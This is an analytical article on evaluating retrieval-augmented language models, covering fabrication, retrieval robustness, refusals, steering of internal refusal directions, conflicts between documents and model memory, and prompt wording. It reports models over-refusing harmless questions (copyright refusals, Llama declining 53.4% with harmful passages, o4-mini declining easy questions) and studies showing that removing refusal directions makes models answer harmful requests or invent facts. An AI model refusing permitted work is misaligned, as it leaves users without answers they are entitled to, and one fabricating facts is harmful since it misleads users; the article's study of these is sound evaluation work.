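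Roig also concludes that a model's family predicts fabrication better than its size. All four GLM models fabricated less than any Llama model, while within Llama 3.1 the rate was 40.0% with 8 billion parameters, 49.5% with 70 billion and 26.5% with 405 billion. Family is a weaker guide for Qwen, whose rates range from 7.0% to 57.4%. Of two Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters each, the original fabricated 57.4% of the time and a later version 25.3%. Since they are the same size, the difference probably comes from training. A model's family is therefore a useful guide only as long as the developer keeps training its models in the same way.

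Roig tried temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 on 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the lowest fabrication in 47% of them and the highest overall accuracy in 60%, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Fabrication was lowest at one of the three higher settings in the other 53%, but this is not a reason to avoid 0, because that figure would be about 75% if temperature made no difference. At 32,000 tokens, the best and worst temperatures typically differed by only about 2 points in overall accuracy.

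Temperature had a much clearer effect on endless repetition. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B ran on until it hit the length limit in 14.1% of its replies at temperature 0 and in 2.1% at temperature 1.0. For GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, the rates were 2.59% and 0.05%. At temperature 0, a model keeps repeating itself once repetition becomes the most probable continuation, while a little randomness can break the loop. Temperature 0 is still a reasonable default for a comparison, but a higher setting is also worth testing with very long contexts.

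### More passages in a different order

RIKER fixes in advance whether the documents hold the answer, so extra length can only hurt. In a real system, retrieving more passages may bring in a missing answer. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested this trade-off at Bloomberg and the University of Michigan in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*. They gave 11 models 1,500 questions with 5 to 100 Wikipedia passages in three orders: best match first, best match last, and shuffled. They also tested the models closed-book, with no passages.

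Let *f*(*q*, *k*, *o*) be the score for question *q* with *k* passages in order *o*, and *f*(*q*, 0) the closed-book score. The study has three measures:

no-degradation rate = share of cases where *f*(*q*, *k*, *o*) ≥ *f*(*q*, 0)

size robustness = share of cases where *f*(*q*, *k*, *o*) ≥ *f*(*q*, *j*, *o*) for every smaller number of passages *j*

order robustness = average of 1 − 2*σ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of *f* across the three orders

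All 11 models scored above 80% on all three, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Most models' average accuracy rose as they received more passages. Cao and colleagues conclude that developers needn't worry much about the number or order of passages.

That conclusion is fair for averages, but high scores can make the models look more consistent than they are. If answers are graded only as right or wrong, a question scores 0.06 when its answer changes with the document order and 1 when it doesn't. An order robustness of 90% therefore means that about one question in nine got a right answer in one order and a wrong one in another. Some of those changes may be errors by the judge model, which agreed with a second judge on 93% of a sample.

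The no-degradation rate also favors models that get few questions right closed-book, because an answer that was already wrong can't get worse. Suppose one model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly closed-book and gets 10 of those wrong when given the documents, while another answers 70 correctly and gets 14 of those wrong. The first has a rate of 90% and the second 86%, although the first lost half of its correct answers and the second only a fifth. This probably explains why Llama 3.1 8B scored as more robust than Llama 3.1 70B. A fairer measure would be the share of correct closed-book answers that a model keeps.

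Retrieval can also make a model perform worse overall. Mistral Large beat o3-mini closed-book, but with retrieved passages it did worse than o3-mini and worse than it had without them. On about 14% of the questions, it answered correctly without the passages but not with them. If it had kept those correct answers, it would have beaten o3-mini with retrieval as well.

The order of the retrieved documents has a small average effect, but the best order differs between models. GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the best match first, and all the other models did best with it last, next to the question. Using one order for every model therefore gives some of them a slight advantage, which is another reason to repeat the test in other orders.

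Cao and colleagues also tried two ways to make models more robust. Adding the model's own closed-book answer to the prompt as a draft helped, but could lower the best accuracy the model reached with documents. Having the model pick out the relevant passages before answering didn't help, perhaps because passages from a real search engine all look relevant.

### Refusals, summaries and repeated text

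A drop in accuracy doesn't show what a model did instead of answering. In *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), Leng, Havens and colleagues at Databricks, a data and AI company, gave 20 models that are now old between 2,000 and 128,000 tokens of retrieved text. They then had GPT-4o sort the failures of some of the models into categories. They concentrated on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. The retriever had found all the relevant documents by 8,000 tokens, so everything beyond that was clutter.

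The models failed in strikingly different ways:

- **Claude 3 Sonnet** refused on copyright grounds. Asked who played Mrs Warboys in the sitcom *One Foot in the Grave*, it replied that it could not reproduce copyrighted material such as song lyrics, and offered a summary.
- **DBRX**, Databricks' own model, summarized. Asked for the top scorer of the 2014 World Cup, it described the table of goalscorers in the passage without naming him.
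- **Mixtral 8x7B** produced repeated or random text. Asked who wrote *On the Origin of Species*, it repeated the Chinese character for "dream".
- **GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B** mostly just gave wrong answers.

Google's safety filter also blocked some prompts to Gemini 1.5 Pro before the model could reply. The blocks became more common as the context grew, even though the text came from Wikipedia. One error message listed a medium probability of sexually explicit content. Leng and colleagues left these cases out of the accuracy scores, so the scores overstate how often a user would have received a correct answer from Gemini. Results should list blocked prompts in their own column, because they leave the user without an answer but are not refusals by the model.

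An earlier Databricks blog post about the same work, available in Japanese as *LLMのロングコンテキストRAGパフォーマンス*, shows how sharply these failures increase with prompt length. Claude 3 Sonnet's copyright failures rose from 3.7% at 16,000 tokens to 21% at 32,000 and 49.5% at 64,000. DBRX's failures to follow the instruction rose from 5.2% at 8,000 tokens to 50.4% at 32,000. The post doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all replies or only of the failed ones, but the rise is steep either way. Databricks suspects that the models were trained to follow instructions mostly on short prompts, which would explain why they fail more often on long ones, but nobody tested this directly.

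The copyright refusals seem to have declined quickly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out less than four months after Claude 3 Sonnet, and its average accuracy was almost the same at 16,000 and 125,000 tokens (71.8% and 70.6%), while the older model's fell from 66.8% to 48.5%. If the newer model had refused as often, its accuracy would have fallen too. This evidence is indirect, because Leng and colleagues didn't publish a breakdown of the newer model's failures.

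Repetition has lasted longer. Roig found endless loops at 128,000 and 200,000 tokens in models released as late as 2025, although they affected only a few percent of replies in most models. Chroma's *Context Rot* reports that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and models from the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families, became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. When asked to copy a long run of repeated words, some models refused or inserted random text. But copying is very different from answering a question, so this doesn't show that the 2024 failures persist in RAG systems.

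An evaluator can catch such failures by reading a few dozen wrong answers at the longest context the system will use. Automatic categories can hide the failures. The "refusal" category in the Databricks study, for instance, combines replies that the answer isn't in the context with refusals to answer at all, including those over copyright.

### Harmful text among the passages

A harmless question can also fail because of what the retriever brings back with the answer. A customer might ask Brindle's assistant about descaling a kettle before returning it, and the retriever might add a safety bulletin on which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed. The prompt then contains something that resembles instructions for making a poison.

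Maskey and colleagues built 2,970 items to measure this effect, 495 of them for testing. Each item pairs a harmless or harmful question with three, five or seven passages, in one of fifteen arrangements of harmless and harmful text. The subjects include medicine, chemistry, law, finance and cybersecurity. The harmful passages came from existing collections of harmful replies, and a language model wrote the harmless ones.

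Llama 3.1 8B declined 53.4% of the harmless questions and Qwen1.5 7B declined 4.7%. Llama's refusals depended on the harmful text as well as the subject of the question. It rarely refused when all the passages were harmless, but its refusals rose steeply with the number of harmful passages. It declined most often on chemistry, followed by medicine and law. Going from three passages to seven with the same kind of arrangement increased refusals by roughly 20% to 25%.

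It is less certain how much of the 53.4% consists of safety refusals, because the test also counts a response as an over-refusal when the model abstains because the passages lack the answer. The answer is probably missing in three of the fifteen arrangements, where every passage is harmful. Those items make up only about a fifth of the test, so they can't account for most of Llama's refusals even if it abstained on all of them. But some of the mixed arrangements may also lack an answer.

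The same problem makes Qwen's 4.7% less impressive. To score that low, Qwen must have answered nearly all the questions, including most of those with no harmless passage to answer from. Muhamed and colleagues found that Qwen1.5 models of every size were very poor at refusing when the context was defective, so this model may rarely decline. Maskey and colleagues attribute the low score to the model reasoning before it replies, but Qwen1.5 predates Qwen's reasoning models.

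A cleaner test would keep the passage with the answer and change only the passages around it, using harmless ones in one version and harmful ones of the same length in the other. If a model answers the first version and declines the second, the harmful text caused the refusal. Adding versions without the answer would show whether the model also abstains when it should.

### How abstention and safety refusal are related inside a model

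Since abstentions and safety refusals can sound alike, several researchers have looked inside models to see whether the two behaviors also share a mechanism.

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers average the activations for prompts that the model should decline and subtract the average for comparable prompts that it should answer. The difference is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Adding it to the activations while the model is running tends to make the model decline more often, and subtracting it tends to make it decline less often.

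Lim and colleagues computed an abstention direction from unsolvable math problems, questions with false premises, and SQuAD 2.0 questions with missing evidence. They computed a safety direction from harmful and harmless requests. In three models, the cosine similarity between the two directions was between 0.25 and 0.68, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

Adding the two directions also produced different kinds of reply. One test question asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. With the abstention direction, Llama 3.1 replied that there was no record of any such person. With the safety direction, it replied, "I can't provide information on that." (The answer is Cleopatra.)

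The direction from SQuAD 2.0 alone could make Llama decline to answer even when the passage contained the answer. Given a passage about the network links that an organization installed in 1999, it replied that the text had no information about them. Only the model's tendency to decline had changed, although such an over-refusal looks like poor reading.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a closer match. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts: one that the model couldn't answer for lack of knowledge, one that it should decline for safety, and an answerable version of each. In six models, the similarity between the two refusal directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79. A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals from the activations also detected knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained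 on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Son and colleagues think a model's earlier layers determine whether it declines, and later layers determine the reason. The overlap may be larger in their data than elsewhere because many of the knowledge questions were on sensitive subjects. For example, a request for a fictional person's phone number could trigger a refusal on privacy grounds as well as one for lack of knowledge.

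At the other extreme, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) found a similarity of only 0.19 between the directions for missing knowledge and safety in Qwen3 4B, and 0.09 between those for ambiguous questions and safety. The three studies used different models, layers and prompts, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but all three found partial overlap between the two behaviors.

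Even with a small overlap, weakening safety refusal led to a fabrication. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa asked Qwen who plays Susie Trenton, a made-up character, in the film *When We First Met*. Qwen originally answered that it didn't recall any such character, but after they subtracted the safety direction, it named an actress who doesn't exist.

Lim and colleagues found an effect the other way around. When they subtracted the abstention direction, which they computed only from harmless questions, all three models began to answer harmful requests that they normally decline. Removing the abstention direction's overlap with the safety direction weakened this effect in two of the models but not in the third, so the measured overlap can't fully explain it.

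Maskey and colleagues propose a remedy for refusals caused by harmful passages. They shift the model's activations toward those it produced for harmless questions that it answered, which cut Llama's over-refusal rate from 53.4% to 4.3%. But they don't report how often the altered model still declined harmful questions, or questions that its passages didn't answer, so either rate could have fallen too.

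The experiments on internal directions used models with at most 12 billion parameters and edited them while they were running. Ordinary retraining may not have the same side effects, and larger models may separate the two behaviors more. Neither is safe to assume, so when a developer announces that a new version refuses less, the unanswerable and harmful items need to be rerun along with the answerable ones.

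## When the documents contradict the model or each other

In the kettle example, the returns page with the dropped zero gave a refund period of 3 days, although the model had learned 30. A few hundred such questions show how often a model follows its documents when they contradict what it learned.

### Measuring which source a model follows

The evaluator first asks each question without the documents and records the answer. A single answer isn't enough, because it may be a guess. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) treated an answer as the model's belief only if the model gave it under every phrasing of the question and rejected the alternative.

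Next, the evaluator supplies a context with a different answer, asks again, and counts four kinds of reply: those that follow the context (*c*), those that follow memory (*m*), those that report the conflict (*r*), and all others (*o*). Then:

context-following rate = *c* / (*c* + *m* + *r* + *o*)

Suppose a test has 100 altered returns-policy pages from well-known shops, and the model has a firm closed-book answer for 80 of them. On those 80, it follows the page 48 times, answers from memory 16 times, reports the conflict 12 times and gives some other reply 4 times. Its context-following rate is 48/80, or 60%.

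The rate depends on which replies researchers count. Some count only replies that choose one source, which gives 48/64, or 75%. Others include the 20 questions on which the model had no prior belief, which would give 68/100, or 68%, if the model followed the page on all of them.

The choice of denominator affects published results too. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 100 questions with a contradicting document and told them to rely on their own knowledge. Llama 4 Maverick's overall rate of following the document is 50.6%, but its rates for obscure, middling and famous facts average 41%. The figures fit if 41 replies followed the document, 40 kept the trained answer, and the overall rate leaves out the other 19, since 41 of 81 is 50.6%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same calculation puts about half of the replies in neither group.

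Including questions that weak models can't answer from memory makes them look more likely to trust a document over what they know. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found that small models almost never answered from memory when a prompt named the wrong author of a book. Several of them couldn't name the right author without that prompt either, so they had no correct answer in memory to give. A fair comparison of two models uses only questions to which both gave a firm closed-book answer.

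### Giving up a correct answer

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often the leading models of the time abandoned correct knowledge. They collected nearly 1,300 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, paired each with a document that contained the answer, and then altered the answer in the document. The altered numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times as much. They replaced names with ones that were slightly different, clearly fictitious or comical.

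The table separates cases in which only the model's closed-book answer was right from cases in which only the document was right.

| Model | Document wrong: followed it (%) | Document wrong: kept own answer (%) | Document right: followed it (%) | Document right: kept own answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 | 7.4 |
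| Llama 3 8B | 52.9 | 20.8 | 79.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 | 5.7 |

Wu and colleagues summarize this as models overriding their correct knowledge more than 60% of the time. That is true of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, but Claude Opus did so at about half that rate. Wu and colleagues also report a "context bias" of 15.7% for Claude Opus and 30.4% for GPT-4o. These are half the figures in the table, probably because the denominator includes an equal number of cases in which the document was right.

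All six models were much better at accepting a document's correction than at rejecting a document's error. When a model had answered wrongly without documents and was then shown a correct one, it kept its wrong answer at most 7.4% of the time.

Models accepted altered values less often when the values were less plausible. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg. It answered 30 mg when given the original document, which had the correct dose, and 45 mg when that figure was altered to 45 mg. When the figure was altered to 300 mg, GPT-4o went back to 20 mg. Some protection against absurd values is useful, but a dose of 45 mg is 50% above the true maximum and could also hurt someone.

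Wu and colleagues also found that a model was less likely to follow the document when it was more confident in its closed-book answer, as measured by the average probability it gave to the answer's words. Each rise of 10 percentage points in that probability lowered the chance of following the document by about 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

One simple correction compares how confident the model is in its answer with and without the document, relative to its usual confidence in each setting, and keeps the answer with the higher relative confidence. With this correction, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the model also ignored correct documents four times as often.

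Adding other passages to the prompt can make a model less likely to follow a false document. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents, GPT-4o followed the false one 38.3% of the time instead of 58.2%. Claude Opus's rate fell less, from 28.7% to 23.7%, and it also followed correct documents less often (77.8% instead of 90.1%).

### Newer models and the effect of the set-up

Jeripity Venkata's main experiment used 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. The contradicting "document" was a single confident sentence with a wrong answer of the right type. In one version, the model received only this sentence and the question. In the other, the model first answered from memory, and in a later turn the user announced a new source that contradicted its answer.

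| Model | Document only: obscure / famous facts (% following it) | After answering from memory: obscure / famous facts (% following it) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 / 98.7 | 95.3 / 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 / 98.7 | 94.6 / 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 / 97.3 | 96.0 / 94.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 / 72.0 | 84.6 / 53.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 / 94.0 | 64.4 / 43.4 |

Given only the document, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it almost every time, even on famous facts. The rate for Claude Opus in 2024 was 31.3%, but the difference doesn't show that Claude has become three times as likely to follow a document, because the tests differed. The 2024 documents included absurd values, while most of the wrong answers here were believable. The 450 questions also include many that the models got wrong closed-book, where they had no correct answer to give up by following the document.

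The comparison between the two versions is more reliable because both used the same questions and false sentences. Once Claude and GPT-5.5 had answered a question about a famous fact, they kept their answer or gave some other reply that didn't follow the false sentence more than a quarter of the time. A chat assistant that answers before it retrieves documents may therefore follow them less than single-question tests suggest.

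Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters false statements about capitals, authors, company founders and other simple facts. Larger models relied on memory more, although the pattern varied between model families. But rewording the question alone shifted the rate at which Qwen3 14B followed the false statement by 95 percentage points. Unrelated prose between the false statement and the question made some models follow the statement more and others less. A longer, coherent passage supporting the false answer made all 31 follow it more.

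Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that how much a model relies on its memory versus the context isn't a stable property of the model. That seems right for prompts as bare as theirs, and probably holds to a lesser degree for prompts in real use. Anyone who reports how often a model follows the context should therefore include the exact prompt and a sample document. A rate measured with someone else's prompt is weak evidence about one's own system.

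### Three kinds of bad context

A model that readily accepts a false document may still be poor at noticing that a document is incomplete. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, tested these abilities separately on 18 models and about 4,900 items:

- **Unanswerable:** a language model edited the passage so that it no longer contained the answer. The right reply was "unknown".
- **Inconsistent:** the prompt contained the original passage and an edited copy with a different answer. The right reply was "conflict".
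- **Counterfactual:** a made-up text supported a wrong answer to a school science question with several options. The right reply was the wrong answer.

Every prompt included an instruction to use only the context. The prompts for the unanswerable and inconsistent items also specified the word to answer with, while those for the counterfactual items did not.

Ming and colleagues show most of the counterfactual scores only in a chart, but *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) lists them.

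| Model | Unanswerable (%) | Inconsistent (%) | Counterfactual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1 | 94.4 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 93.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.8 | 85.5 | 41.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.9 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6 | 37.2 | 68.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 54.6 | 24.9 | 55.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.3 | 27.1 | 55.7 |
| Phi-3 medium (14B) | 7.4 | 4.0 | 60.8 |
| Phi-3 mini (3.8B) | 6.3 | 2.6 | 75.7 |

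GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly with no context, but when given a made-up text, it gave the text's answer only 47.5% of the time. Unclear texts don't seem to be the main cause, since people found the intended answer in 95% of a sample. Only 68.9% of the texts contain the exact answer phrase, but most models showed a similar drop on the texts that do.

Ming and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily more faithful. In each model family in the table, the larger model was better at recognizing when the answer was missing. But the larger Llama and Phi models did worse than the smaller ones on counterfactual texts, perhaps because they had more science knowledge that conflicted with the texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, with strong science knowledge and a high counterfactual score.

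Phi-3 mini had the best counterfactual score of all 18 models but did very poorly on the other two tasks. It probably gave whatever answer the text seemed to offer. A model can therefore get a high counterfactual score either by interpreting the documents accurately or by repeating any answer they appear to contain.

### Familiar names without a contradiction

A model's memory can affect its answer even when nothing in the document contradicts that memory. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions for each. They then made ten versions of each text, replacing the real names, dates and numbers with invented ones. They used rules to keep each version logically consistent, so that parts still added up to their totals and events stayed in order.

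All nine models tested did worse on the invented versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, which means its error rate rose by nearly 80%, from 4.3% to 7.7%. The largest drop, 15.7 points, was for one small model on one type of question.

The models rarely gave the real answers to the invented questions. On questions that needed reasoning, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers matched the real one. This suggests that the models had not been recalling the real answers instead of working them out. Familiar names seem to make a text easier to reason about in some other way, but Tighidet and colleagues don't settle how.

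Testing models on invented companies and people, so that they can't answer from memory, therefore gives slightly lower scores than testing them on familiar material. The nine models rank in the same order on the real and invented versions, except that Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B Think swap places.

As Tighidet and colleagues replaced more of a text's details with invented ones, accuracy fell until about half had changed, then partly recovered. In a half-changed text, a real person may have the wrong birthplace or a real company the wrong founding year, so the text contradicts the model's knowledge. Business documents can have the same mixture, for example when a familiar product gets new terms.

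### Documents that disagree

Retrieved documents often contradict one another even when the question is clear. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) reports that Google Search returned conflicting answers for about 25% of the unambiguous questions tested, and almost 40% of those beginning with "How".

Models are good at spotting a contradiction when the prompt asks them to look for one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet spotted 94.4% of contradictions when it could answer "conflict" and had two nearly identical passages to compare. But on the office documents in *EnterpriseRAG*, even the best model flagged fewer than half of the contradictions. The "conflict" instruction also lowered accuracy on consistent passages, from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

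Sun and colleagues gave each model one passage that agreed with what it had learned in training and one that contradicted it, and counted a response as fully right only if it included both answers. When the contradiction was plausible, GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 and OLMo2 13B, a far smaller and older model, scored 60.9.

When a model does pick a side, the number of passages on that side matters, even if they all repeat the same thing. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, built GroupQA, a set of 1,635 disputed yes/no questions with 15,058 web passages, an average of nine per question. In one experiment, every passage opposed the model's original answer, and the passages either came from different sources or paraphrased a single passage.

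| Model | Changed its answer: different sources (%) | Changed its answer: paraphrases of one source (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 FL | 63.7 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9 | 69.8 |

The experiment used 200 questions, so a 7-point gap in a single model could be due to chance, but all four models shifted in the same direction. Differences in text quality may explain part of the gap. A language model wrote the paraphrases, while three quarters of the web passages had the lowest rating for evidence, and one that Naphade prints is only an entry from a reference list. For Llama, different sources were more persuasive when there were one or two passages, and repetition became more persuasive only as the number of passages grew.

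Still, if ten websites copy one wrong press release, a RAG system's retriever may return five of the copies, and the model may treat them as sources that agree. Removing near-duplicates before they reach the prompt is an easy precaution.

Repetition had less effect once the prompt contained a passage on each side. In that case, extra passages from different sources influenced Llama 3.1 70B more than paraphrases did, but this wasn't consistently true of the smaller models. The order of the passages had a small effect. Llama was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the passage supporting it came first.

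Naphade also concludes that larger models change their beliefs much less when given evidence, and puts the difference between Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-R1 8B at about tenfold. That looks too large, because the formula Naphade fitted to ten models implies that going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters reduces the average change by only about a third. Fouilhé and colleagues did find an effect in the same direction on simple facts.

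When asked which passage decided its answer, Llama 3.1 70B named the right one on only 26% of 200 questions, so asking the model is a poor way to investigate. Naphade identified the deciding passage by removing each passage in turn and measuring how much the answer changed. Anyone can run the same test on a system whose answers look odd.

### Whether a model should ever overrule its documents

When a document looks wrong, some people who build and test these systems want the model to follow it strictly, while others want the model to flag or correct obvious errors.

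The best argument for strict adherence to the documents is that when one contradicts what the model learned in training, the model usually can't tell whether the document is wrong or just more recent. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of football's World Cup. Argentina held the title from 2022 until it lost the 2026 final to Spain, so a model trained before that match will name the wrong champion if it relies on its training. A model that replaces a shop's new refund period with the old one will misinform every customer, and it will be most confident where the old rule was best known. The model has even less to check private documents against.

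Strict answers can also be traced to a page in the documents, unlike facts drawn from the model's training. When a strict answer is wrong, someone can find the faulty page and correct it for everyone. Strict answers also suit a lawyer who asks what a contract provides. The lawyer needs the clause as written, including any mistake, because the dispute may be about that mistake.

The argument for letting a model object to a retrieved document is that some documents contain errors almost any reader would notice. A nurse who asks for a maximum dose and receives ten times the true figure, with a citation, is worse off than one who receives no answer. Wu and colleagues cite Google's search summaries, which in 2024 advised people to put glue on pizza, presumably because the system had retrieved a joke. Attackers can also plant false documents. Jeripity Venkata warns that models that follow nearly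 any document are easy to correct but also easy to mislead.

How often the documents are wrong largely decides which policy gives more correct answers. Take only the cases in which the model and the document disagree and one of them is right, and let *e* be the share in which the document is wrong. Compared with always following the document, a model that uses its own judgment gains when it rightly keeps its answer, which it does in a share *h* of the cases with a wrong document. It loses when it wrongly keeps its answer, in a share *w* of the cases with a right one. Judgment gives more correct answers if:

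*h* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*), that is, if *e* > *w* / (*h* + *w*)

In the 2024 figures for Claude Opus, *h* is 0.585 and *w* is 0.042, so judgment is better when the document is wrong in more than about 7% of disagreements. For GPT-4o, the threshold is about 11%. Real errors are often less blatant than a tenfold dose, which would lower *h* and raise the threshold. If Claude Opus caught only one error in five, the threshold would be about 17%.

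A firm's price list that is updated every week is probably below these thresholds, since nearly every disagreement will come from the model's outdated memory. Pages from the open web could easily be above them. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is clearly false for drug doses.

According to Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide*, the model may go back to its training data when the context contradicts real-world facts, for instance if the prompt states that crabs are fictional. Developers who want the model to accept such a context should tell it that the context is the only source of truth. The guide's sample wording goes further and tells the model to treat the context "as the absolute limit of truth" and anything outside it as completely untruthful. This instruction suits a contract archive, but it would also forbid the model from warning a nurse that a document conflicts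 with what it learned in training.

A model can avoid most of this dilemma by giving the document's answer, attributing it to the document, and adding its doubt: "The returns page gives 3 days, but Brindle's has usually allowed 30, so please check with the shop." The customer learns what the page contains, and the shop may learn that a zero is missing. Answering "30 days" without explanation is the worst reply for traceability, because the customer can't tell that the figure didn't come from the page. A model that doubts every recent change will give needless warnings, so an evaluator should also count warnings on correct documents.

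### How a test takes sides

In a counterfactual test, an answer is correct only if it follows the document, even when the document is false. In one FaithEval item, the question is why a tree branch floats on water, and the made-up text explains that wood is magnetic. Ming and colleagues count "wood is magnetic" as the right answer. A model that replies "wood is buoyant" gets no credit, although Wu and colleagues would count its resistance to the false document as a success.

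The page with the dropped zero would produce the same reversal.

| Reply | If the document's answer is right (FaithEval) | If the true answer is right (ClashEval) | If both answers are required (Sun and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 days." | Right | Wrong | Incomplete |
| "30 days." | Wrong | Right | Incomplete |
| "The page gives 3 days, but Brindle's usually allows 30, so please check." | Right if mentioning "3 days" is enough, wrong if it must be the only answer | Depends on how the scorer treats two answers | Right |

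GPT-4o's 47.5% on counterfactual texts is a poor result for a contract archive but possibly a good one for a system that searches the open web. The evaluator has to decide which behavior the system needs before scoring. If the evaluator also publishes the shares of answers that followed the context, followed the model's memory and reported the conflict, readers with other needs can judge the results for themselves.

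However, a judge model may not apply the chosen standard. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommended sandpaper and motor oil for treating toothache at home. The question was whether home treatment is possible, and the expected answer from the passage was yes. One model repeated the passage's advice, which amounts to a yes, but the judge, GPT-4o, marked the reply incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 replies, GPT-4o agreed with a human less than two humans agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). When a test rewards answers that are faithful to the documents but false, a person should check a sample of the replies the judge marked incorrect.

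## How the wording of the prompt changes the result

When Thakur and colleagues restricted their models to the context, they found that changing the prompt can affect how often a model declines to answer as much as changing the model can. A prompt writer usually has to decide first whether to forbid outside knowledge.

### Forbidding outside knowledge

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to run on a small computer, with questions about well-known subjects such as the Eiffel Tower. The prompt included a typical grounding instruction, "Answer the question based ONLY on the provided context", and an instruction to reply "Not enough information" if the context fell short. Each row of the table covers 147 runs.

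| Passages in the prompt | Correct (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, with an instruction to answer from its own knowledge | 83.7 | 0 |
| Retrieved for the question | 77.6 | 12.2 |
| True but off the topic | 0 | 100 |

Without passages, the model could answer most of the questions correctly, but it answered none of them when given off-topic passages. The prompt required it to refuse in that case, so all 147 refusals were correct by the evaluator's rules, though a user might disagree. For example, when asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages but "Not enough information" with the retrieved passages, because the search had not found relevant ones.

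The runs cover only 37 distinct questions, so the six-point gap between the first two rows may be chance, but the fall to zero can't be chance. Fasolino didn't test off-topic passages without the restriction, so it isn't clear how much of the effect comes from the word "ONLY" and how much from giving the model a phrase for declining.

Fasolino also altered facts in the retrieved passages. When all three passages were false, the model failed to answer 72% of the questions it had got right before, mostly because it declined to answer. Some replies repeated an altered fact, and in 57.6% of those the model also declined to answer. For example, it gave the wrong city and then said it had too little information. A search for refusal phrases would count such a reply as a refusal, although it gives the user a false fact.

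Models also differ in how well they follow the same grounding instruction. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) gave 13 models 600 queries from business chatbots. The prompt included the sentence "Only use information from the knowledge snippets to answer user questions", a fixed apology to use when the snippets didn't answer the question, and long rules on tone, length and format. The table lists nine of the models.

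| Model | Rule violations | Correct (%) | Unsupported (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 660 | 88 | 3 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 731 | 86 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 782 | 87 | 7 | 5 |
| o4-mini | 812 | 78 | 5 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,061 | 83 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 1,094 | 82 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 1,121 | 80 | 5 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,202 | 81 | 8 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,330 | 76 | 8 | 16 |

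Every model went beyond the snippets at least once. How well a model followed the other rules did not reliably predict how well it followed this one. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking broke far more rules than GPT-4.1 but gave fewer than half as many unsupported answers. The declined column counts both right and wrong refusals, though Tripathi and colleagues report that o4-mini often declined questions it could easily have answered. Claude Sonnet 4 was both the judge and one of the models tested, so its own scores may be slightly too high.

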